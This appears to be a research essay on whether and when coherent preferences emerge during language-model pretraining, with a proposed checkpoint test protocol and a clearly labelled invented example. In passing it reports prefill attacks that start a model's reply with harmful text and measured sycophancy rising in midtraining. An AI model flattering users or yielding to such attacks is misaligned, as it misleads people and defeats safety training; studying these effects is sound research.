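Another of their tests gives the model about 90 unremarkable facts about a historical figure, then asks who the person is and follow-up questions that depend on knowing this, such as the name of the person's doctor. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo 3 32B identified Adolf Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Each figure has only five test questions, so a few unstable answers could produce a swing that large. Still, the result suggests that a model can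 retain knowledge while its ability to apply it fluctuates.

It is unclear whether preference questions would behave like the arithmetic or like the stable datasets. A typical preference prompt contains no misleading pattern of answers, but a model can still answer without reading the options by defaulting to one letter. A strong letter bias can make a clear preference look like indifference even after averaging over both orders, as in the earlier example where 73% became 51%. If such a bias came and went between checkpoints, measured decisiveness would collapse and recover even though the preference never changed.

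### What post-training can put in

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied the share of examples that gave one group's answer, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Every training run began with fine-tuning because the models first had to learn to answer with an option number. Some runs then added preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or both.

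After fine-tuning alone, eleven copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model ranged from never siding with the Democratic majority to siding with it 99% of the time. The models also leaned further to one side than their fine-tuning data did. Counting only the most likely answers doesn't explain this amplification, because it persisted when the researchers compared full probability distributions.

This is a simple way post-training could raise coherence. Even when the training examples disagree, the model ends up with a more one-sided view than the examples contain. Preference optimisation in particular produced confident answers whatever the mixture of examples, which would raise decisiveness even if the order of preferences stayed the same.

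The models' lean toward one group also carried over, more weakly, to survey questions outside the training data. But these models were trained directly on the kind of question used to test them, whereas ordinary post-training presumably contains few comparisons between unrelated things such as a kayak and a parrot. Siding with one group also doesn't mean that a model's preferences are transitive.

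The base model can still affect the results of later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists the top-ranked words early and late in the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model built on Gemma had "sonder" among its top words at both points, and one built on Llama had "imagination". These differences between model families lasted through thousands of steps, although rankings of single words are only loosely related to choices between outcomes.

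Wen and colleagues found a larger effect. They applied the same post-training to two OLMo 3 32B checkpoints, taken at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. The earlier checkpoint then resisted 53% of attacks that start the model's reply with harmful text, while the later one resisted only 21%. They chose these checkpoints for their different results on the tests of easy patterns, so two chosen at random might differ less.

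### Does post-training reveal an ordering or build one?

On one reading, pretraining produces an ordering of outcomes and post-training makes it visible. A base model could have a complete ordering even if its sampled answers look like noise. Suppose it favours the parrot over the bicycle by 0.2 logits, the bicycle over the train ticket by 0.2, and the parrot over the ticket by 0.4. Its sampled answers form a loop 24% of the time, and its decisiveness is 0.13. If post-training multiplies all three gaps by ten, the loop rate falls to 3% and decisiveness rises to 0.83, but the ordering stays the same.

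On the other reading, post-training creates much of the coherence. The base model has learned what choices many different writers would make, but it has no settled way of picking which writer to answer as. Post-training teaches it to answer as one character with one set of priorities.

The work on hidden states supports the first reading. Base models contain directions for traits and for valence, and at least the trait directions are present from the start of pretraining. Moore and colleagues' finding that base models answered value-laden questions more consistently than fine-tuned ones also supports this reading. Evidence from behaviour supports the second reading. Models with the same base differ widely in decisiveness, fine-tuning can push one base model towards opposite opinions, and the details of sycophancy form mostly after pretraining. The large gap between GLM-4.5 Base and its post-trained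 version on the value ladders doesn't settle which reading is right, because the two models were measured differently.

In Huang and Cai's data, models that share a base mostly don't yield on much the same accounts, which suggests that post-training does more than reveal what pretraining built. Versions of OLMo-3 7B that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning on examples, are an exception. The base model's pattern predicted their final one with scores between 0.33 and 0.94. How much of the base model's pattern survives therefore depends on the kind of post-training, and the usual recipe of fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation seems to overwrite a good deal of it.

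A combination of the two readings fits the evidence best. Pretraining produces scales, such as pleasant to unpleasant, and post-training connects them to choices and sets how much each one counts. Outcomes that are far apart on every scale, like a kayak and an asteroid strike, might then be ranked in the same order by the base model and the models post-trained from it, while the ranking of close outcomes would depend on the post-training method. This is still a conjecture for preferences between outcomes, since nobody has compared the rankings of a base model and its post-trained versions with a method that works equally well on both.

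The readings differ in what they imply about whether coherence emerges abruptly. If pretraining builds the ordering, then the ordering forms at some point or over some period, but sampled answers are a poor way to tell when. A sharp rise in their coherence during midtraining or fine-tuning would show when the model learned to express its preferences, perhaps trillions of tokens after they formed. The gaps between logits would be a better measure of when they formed.

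If post-training produces most of the coherence, coherence might stay close to chance throughout pretraining, and neither "gradual" nor "abrupt" would describe it. The later increase would look sudden next to pretraining only because post-training is so short (the Qwen control's entire fine-tuning took 246 steps).

On the combined view, a jump within pretraining is most likely when instruction data enter the mix. The model would already have the scales it needs, and the new data could teach it to use them within a few thousand steps, much as sycophancy more than doubled in OLMo-3 7B. The jump would be real, but the developer's choice of data would determine when it happened. A run that included the same instruction data from the first step might show no jump.

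## Testing a training run and judging a claim

Tracking preference coherence closely through a pretraining run would take little compute, because developers have already released the checkpoints and someone only has to ask each one the same questions. It is harder to design a test that distinguishes a jump in coherence from a jump in something else.

### Choosing a run

The main candidates are Pythia and OLMo 3. Pythia has one run at each of ten model sizes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine more runs at each of the five smallest sizes, with different initial weights and data order.

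| | PolyPythias | Pythia | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 14 to 410 million | 14 million to 12 billion | 7 and 32 billion |
| Runs per size | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens in main pretraining | 300 billion | 300 billion | 5.9 trillion (7B), 5.5 trillion (32B) |
| Checkpoints per run | 154 | 154 | about 1,400 (7B), about 650 (32B) |
| Usual spacing | 2.1 billion tokens | 2.1 billion tokens | 4.2 billion (7B), 8.4 billion (32B) |
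| First checkpoint after step 0 | 2 million tokens | 2 million tokens | 4.2 billion (7B), 8.4 billion (32B) |

The OLMo 3 figures come from the step numbers and token counts in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), and Moskvoretskii and colleagues give the same checkpoint spacing for the 7B model. The count for the 32B model assumes that the developer, Ai2, kept a checkpoint every thousand steps for that model too.

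PolyPythias is the only one with repeated runs, but its models are probably too weak for this test. Van der Wal and colleagues found that all of its models scored at chance on four of the harder multiple-choice benchmarks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly, and that cutoff would exclude four of the five PolyPythias sizes. Even the 12-billion-parameter Pythia may perform poorly, because every Pythia run stops at 300 billion tokens and OLMo-7B-0424 needed about 400 billion to rise above chance on MMLU with answer letters.

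OLMo 3 7B is therefore the best choice for the main test. The first step is to give its final checkpoint some factual questions in the preference format. If it fails them, the coherence curve will be flat whatever the model prefers. The largest PolyPythias model is worth the same quick check, because ten usable seeds would be very valuable.

A single OLMo 3 run can't show whether the timing of a jump depends on the seed. A cheaper test than a second full run is to repeat only the stretch that contains the jump, starting from a checkpoint just before it and shuffling the data differently. This is technically possible, since Wen and colleagues continued training from OLMo 3 checkpoints with the saved optimiser states. Repeating 100 billion tokens with the 7B model would take roughly 3,000 GPU-hours, or $6,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that *Olmo 3* uses. The repeats would share everything the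 model learned before that checkpoint, so they would probably understate how much the timing varies between independent runs.

Some variation arises even without a new seed. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* repeats the start of an earlier run from the same initial weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. The results differ from the original because training on this scale is not deterministic. Both versions have checkpoints at 21, 42 and 63 billion tokens, so a researcher can measure how much a score varies between the two runs when nobody has deliberately changed anything.

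### Choosing checkpoints and questions

A change could come at 50 billion tokens or at 2 trillion, so the test should space its checkpoints evenly on a logarithmic scale, which covers every doubling of training tokens equally. In the OLMo 3 7B run, about 50 checkpoints are enough for each to come 13% more tokens into training than the last, except in the first 34 billion tokens. Only eight checkpoints were saved in that stretch, and the test should use all of them.

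This spacing is weakest at the end of the run, where a 13% gap is about 680 billion tokens. Wider spacing leaves even larger gaps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints of the same model at step numbers that double from 1,000 to 1,024,000, so one gap is 2.1 trillion tokens, more than a third of the run.

The limit here is 85 checkpoints, which leaves 35 to choose. Ten should be right next to checkpoints already in the set, to show how much the scores fluctuate over a few billion tokens. Another ten should come from midtraining, where new data could raise the scores. The last 15 should be chosen after the first results are in, from the part of training where the curve is steepest.

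The test should use 12,500 pairs, as many as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used, drawn at random from the 500 outcomes so that each outcome is in 50 pairs. The pairs should stay the same at every checkpoint. A random set of this size contains all three pairs for about 20,000 triples of outcomes, so computing the cycle probability requires no extra questions.

### The cost

Asking about each pair in both orders at 85 checkpoints takes

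12,500 × 2 × 85 = 2,125,000 queries

per run. This assumes that the researcher reads the probabilities of the two letters directly. Sampling 20 answers per pair, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would take ten times as many.

If a prompt has about 100 tokens, the total is 213 million tokens. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so the 7B model needs about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A modern GPU running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about two hours, and the 32B model would take a little over nine. Even at a tenth of that speed, the computation would cost about $40 for the 7B model and $190 for the 32B model. Moving the files may be the bigger problem, since 85 copies of the 7B model are about 1.2 terabytes and 85 copies of the 32B model are about 5.4 terabytes.

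### What to record at each checkpoint

The first step is a format control, in which the model answers questions with known answers about 500 of the pairs, such as which option mentions a kayak, with each pair shown in both orders. This adds 4% to the cost. The results to record are the accuracy, the share of probability on the two answer letters, and the size of the position bias. Position bias can create an apparent trend in coherence, as it may have done on the work tasks of Wang and colleagues.

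A rise very early in training needs one more check, because the readout is also changing then. The readout is the matrix that multiplies the hidden state in the last step of producing an answer, and it has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000. The model wrongly scored "is" above "are", but applying the final checkpoint's readout to the same hidden state reversed the order. In Pythia, the readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In small models trained from scratch, raising the learning rate of the readout alone closed this gap between hidden states and answers sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

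Researchers can apply the same swap to preferences by computing the scores for "A" and "B" from an early checkpoint's hidden state with the final checkpoint's readout. If the choices become more coherent, part of the later rise in coherence reflects only when the model learned to express what it already represented. Researchers have to choose the readout before seeing the results, because trying dozens and keeping the best would inflate the score.

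The main scores are calculated from logits corrected for position bias. Decisiveness and cycle probability are graded measures, while the share of loops among the likelier answers is a threshold measure. Calculating cycle probability from both the raw and the fitted probabilities helps check whether one scale describes the choices. Chawla and colleagues used a stricter version of this check for sampled answers, simulating the inconsistencies that noise alone would produce.

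A utility model should be judged by how well it predicts pairs it was not fitted to. A tester can split the 12,500 pairs into five groups, fit utilities to four, predict the fifth, and repeat until each group has been predicted once. For comparison, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an average held-out accuracy of 94.4% for seven finished models, with separate fits for religions, animals, countries and policies. The lowest of the 28 results was 88.9%. The paper uses 85% as the minimum accuracy for trusting a fit. That is sensible for finished models, but using the same cutoff to date the emergence of coherence would make a gradual improvement look abrupt.

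The next step is to correlate each checkpoint's fitted utilities with those of the previous checkpoint. Coherence can rise because an existing ordering becomes firmer or because a new one replaces it, and this correlation stays high only in the first case. Noise also lowers the correlation, so it should be compared with the value expected if the underlying ordering hadn't changed. To estimate that value, one can fit utilities to two random halves of the pairs and correlate them. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full set is about 2r / (1 + r). Two checkpoints with the same underlying ordering and reliabilities R₁ and R₂ should then correlate at about √(R₁R₂). Repeating the same questions wouldn't measure the noise, because reading the probabilities directly gives the same values every time. The split-half estimate covers only noise from the choice of pairs, so it helps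 to retest a few checkpoints with different wording.

Correlating the utilities with the length of each description and the frequency of its words can also help show whether a model is coherent for a shallow reason. Seeds can agree for shallow reasons too. On two science tests, chance-adjusted agreement between PolyPythias seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. Many of the early answers may have followed simple word statistics that every run picks up. In the same study, a strong lean towards male words such as "he" appeared suddenly between steps 100 and 1,000, while the models were learning grammatical gender.

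The last step is to put an interval around every score by resampling the 500 outcomes with replacement, refitting the utilities, and repeating this 1,000 times. Resampling individual comparisons would make the intervals too narrow, because the 12,500 comparisons aren't independent: each outcome appears in 50 of them. Using the same resamples at every checkpoint also gives an interval for the change between any two checkpoints. There are 84 changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so about four of their 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance. None of these intervals covers variation between training runs.

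### Testing for a jump

It is better to analyse each run separately before averaging, because jumps at different steps can average out to a slope. For each score, researchers can compare the fit of an S-curve, which can be steep but has no gap, with the fit of two straight lines with a break between them. They can then repeat the comparison with tokens on a linear and on a logarithmic axis.

Change-point software can detect breaks in a score that rises steadily. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies it to a graded score, the gap in predictability between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and treats each detected point as a qualitative transition. A graded score avoids threshold effects but can still produce false breaks, because many detectors model the data as a series of flat levels, and splitting a perfectly steady climb into two such levels already removes three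 quarters of its variance.

A few extreme values can also make a temporary rise look like a lasting change. *The Ignition Index* (2026) measures the steepness of a fitted S-curve at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M. Its detector places a change at step 256, with an average steepness of 39.6 before and 66.0 after. But most values from step 4,000 onwards lie between about 10 and 30, below the earlier average. The later average is higher because of a few extreme values soon after step 256, and the paper attributes the one at step 1,000 to noisy curve fitting.

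A fairer test is which curve better predicts checkpoints that were not used to fit either one. Those checkpoints should lie inside the steep stretch, because both curves will do well everywhere else. This test is one purpose of the 15 reserved checkpoints. Absolute error is safer than squared error here. If the break is slightly misplaced, one held-out checkpoint falls on the wrong side of it, and the prediction there is off by the full height of the jump. With a jump of 0.36, that single miss counts as much as 144 ordinary errors of 0.03 under squared error, but only as much as 12 under absolute error. *Cross-validation for change-point regression* (2021) shows that squared error can systematically favour too many or too few breaks, even when the real changes are easy to see.

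Whichever curve fits better, researchers should report the token counts at which 10% and 90% of the change is complete. This range is more informative than the word "abrupt", and readers can compare it with the length of the run and the spacing of the checkpoints. An S-curve can be steep enough to look like a break. If its 10–90% range is shorter than the gap between checkpoints, researchers can't distinguish the two from the data and can report only an upper limit on how long the change took.

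*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* fits three straight segments to the curve (waiting, rising and levelling off) and takes the point where the first two meet as the start of the transition. This works well for comparing runs once a transition is established, but it can't show that one occurred, because almost any curve will give such a point.

The new level also has to last, so a test should cover several neighbouring checkpoints after the rise. OLMo 3 32B lost and regained an arithmetic ability within 40 billion tokens. Separate results for each topic also help, because in Wen and colleagues' tests, a checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on a similar one, although less so in the larger models.

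### An example with invented data

The numbers below are invented. They describe a 7B model with the same token budget as OLMo 3 7B, and the table shows some of the first 50 checkpoints. The cycle probabilities are roughly what the Thurstonian model predicts from the decisiveness if the outcomes' utilities follow a bell curve.

| Billion tokens | Format accuracy | Decisiveness | Cycle probability | Loops among likelier answers | Correlation with previous row |
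|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50% | 0.00 | 25.0% | 25% | – |
| 440 | 52% | 0.01 | 25.0% | 24% | 0.03 |
| 500 | 95% | 0.11 | 24.3% | 9% | 0.21 |
| 800 | 98% | 0.12 | 24.2% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 1,050 | 98% | 0.12 | 24.2% | 8% | 0.86 |
| 1,190 | 98% | 0.48 | 13.7% | 2% | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 99% | 0.49 | 13.3% | 2% | 0.95 |
| 5,900 | 99% | 0.50 | 12.9% | 1% | 0.93 |

Between 440 and 500 billion tokens, format accuracy rose from 52% to 95%. If the model's preferences had a constant decisiveness of 0.12, this improvement alone would raise measured decisiveness from about 0.005 to about 0.108, which matches the table. This first rise therefore gives no sign that the preferences changed, although counting only loops among the likelier answers would suggest that coherence emerged in this interval.

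Format accuracy stays level during the second rise, so something else must explain it. The first pass tested no checkpoints between 1,050 and 1,190 billion tokens, a 13% increase, so the S-curve and the break fit equally well. Suppose the researcher then tests five reserved checkpoints in this gap.

| Billion tokens | Decisiveness | Used for | S-curve | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,070 | 0.13 | fitting | – | – |
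| 1,095 | 0.17 | testing | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 1,115 | 0.29 | fitting | – | – |
| 1,140 | 0.44 | testing | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 1,160 | 0.47 | fitting | – | – |

The S-curve's predictions are within about 0.01 of the measured values at both test checkpoints. The break's predictions are off by 0.05 and 0.04, even with the break placed as favourably as possible. On the S-curve, the rise goes from 10% to 90% complete between about 1,090 and 1,145 billion tokens. This is 0.9% of the run, and the rise is continuous across about 13 saved checkpoints. Calling it abrupt is reasonable if the report also gives the range.

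The last column of the first table shows an unexpected change in the preference ordering. If the reliability of the utilities is 0.88 at 1,050 billion tokens and 0.97 at 1,190 billion, an unchanged ordering would give a correlation of about 0.92 between the two sets. The observed correlation is 0.31, so a new ordering has largely replaced the old one. If the old utilities also correlated at −0.80 with description length and the new ones at only −0.15, the weak preferences before the jump were mostly a tendency to pick the shorter description.

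With one run, the researcher still can't tell whether the timing was luck. The natural next step would be to repeat training from 1,050 to 1,190 billion tokens a few times.

### From pattern to verdict

| Pattern | Verdict | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Only threshold scores jump, while graded scores rise steadily | Coherence grew gradually, and the scoring made the jump | Split the graded scores by topic, in case the average hides jumps |
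| Coherence and the format control jump together | The model learned to answer, and the date of coherence is unknown | Correct for format accuracy and see whether any rise remains |
| Every graded score jumps, at a different time in each seed, with the format control level | Coherence emerged abruptly, at a time that depends partly on chance | Look for spikes in the training loss |
| Every graded score jumps at the same time in each seed, with the format control level | Coherence emerged abruptly, at a time set by the training recipe | Look for a change of data or learning rate at that step |
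| Graded scores rise steadily in every run | Coherence grew gradually | Examine individual triples as well as averages |
| Coherence stays near chance until midtraining or post-training | The main pretraining stage shows no emergence to classify | Compare logit gaps and hidden states before and after, in case preferences existed unexpressed |
| Coherence rises and collapses repeatedly | The model has no stable level of coherence | Check whether position bias rises and falls too |

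The check for loss spikes matters because some seeds produce unusual runs. In PolyPythias, two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had loss spikes, and the same two had unusual final accuracy. A change in coherence in such a run may reflect a training fault more than how preferences normally develop.

### Questions for a published claim

Most weak claims about sudden coherence should fail at least one of these questions.

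- Do all the points come from one training run? A plot of finished models can't answer a question about training time.
- How many checkpoints lie inside the rise? If there are none, "sudden" describes the spacing of the checkpoints.
- Does the jump appear in a graded score, and on both a linear and a logarithmic axis?
- What happened to factual questions in the same format over the same steps?
- Did a smooth curve get a fair chance to predict held-out checkpoints?
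- Do the error bars cover outcomes, seeds or both? A narrow interval over outcomes doesn't show that a second run would do the same.
- Did the researchers choose the score before they saw the curves? With seven scores and several topics, one of them may well jump by chance.
- Did anything else change at that step? For OLMo 3 32B, the developers ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the resulting weights, so a jump at the merged model might come from the merging.

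A claim that coherence grows smoothly needs similar scrutiny. The researcher may have missed a sudden jump by averaging over seeds or topics, or by using too few checkpoints.

### How often to test preferences during training

A developer would need little extra computing power to run these tests. Running the full set of questions at all 1,400 checkpoints of a 7B run would mean processing about 3.5 billion tokens of prompts, compared with 5.9 trillion tokens of training. Processing a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so the tests would add around 0.02% to the run's computation. Staff time to look at the results is probably scarcer than computing power.

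If coherence grows gradually, testing at every doubling of the token count is enough, and the team can use each result to check the forecast made from earlier ones. The same schedule works if only threshold scores jump, as long as the team tracks the graded scores. A team that cares about the preference loops themselves, for instance because someone could exploit an agent that trades in circles, should test more often as the graded scores approach the point where loops disappear.

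When preference coherence jumps at the same point as performance on the format control, the factual questions, which take little compute, are worth asking at every checkpoint, and the full preference test can wait until the model passes them. Before then, a failure to find consistent values isn't reassuring, because the test couldn't have detected them.

If coherence rises abruptly and at unpredictable times, the team needs to test every saved checkpoint. The timing in a previous run doesn't predict the timing in this one, and a test result is little evidence about the model beyond the next few checkpoints. In the invented run, tests at 1,050 and 1,190 billion tokens would have missed the whole transition. If the timing is the same in every seed, the team can concentrate its tests on the expected window, but a new recipe may move that window.

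If scores fluctuate, one checkpoint is never enough, and a team choosing where to start post-training should test its neighbours too.

If coherence appears only after the main pretraining stage, most tests should be run during midtraining and post-training, with several in each stage. Sycophancy in OLMo-3 7B more than doubled within 2,000 steps of midtraining, so testing only at the start and end of that stage would show the rise but not whether it was gradual or abrupt. Outside researchers don't always have the checkpoints they need for these tests. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* model card, only the final few post-training checkpoints of that model are available because of a checkpointing problem.
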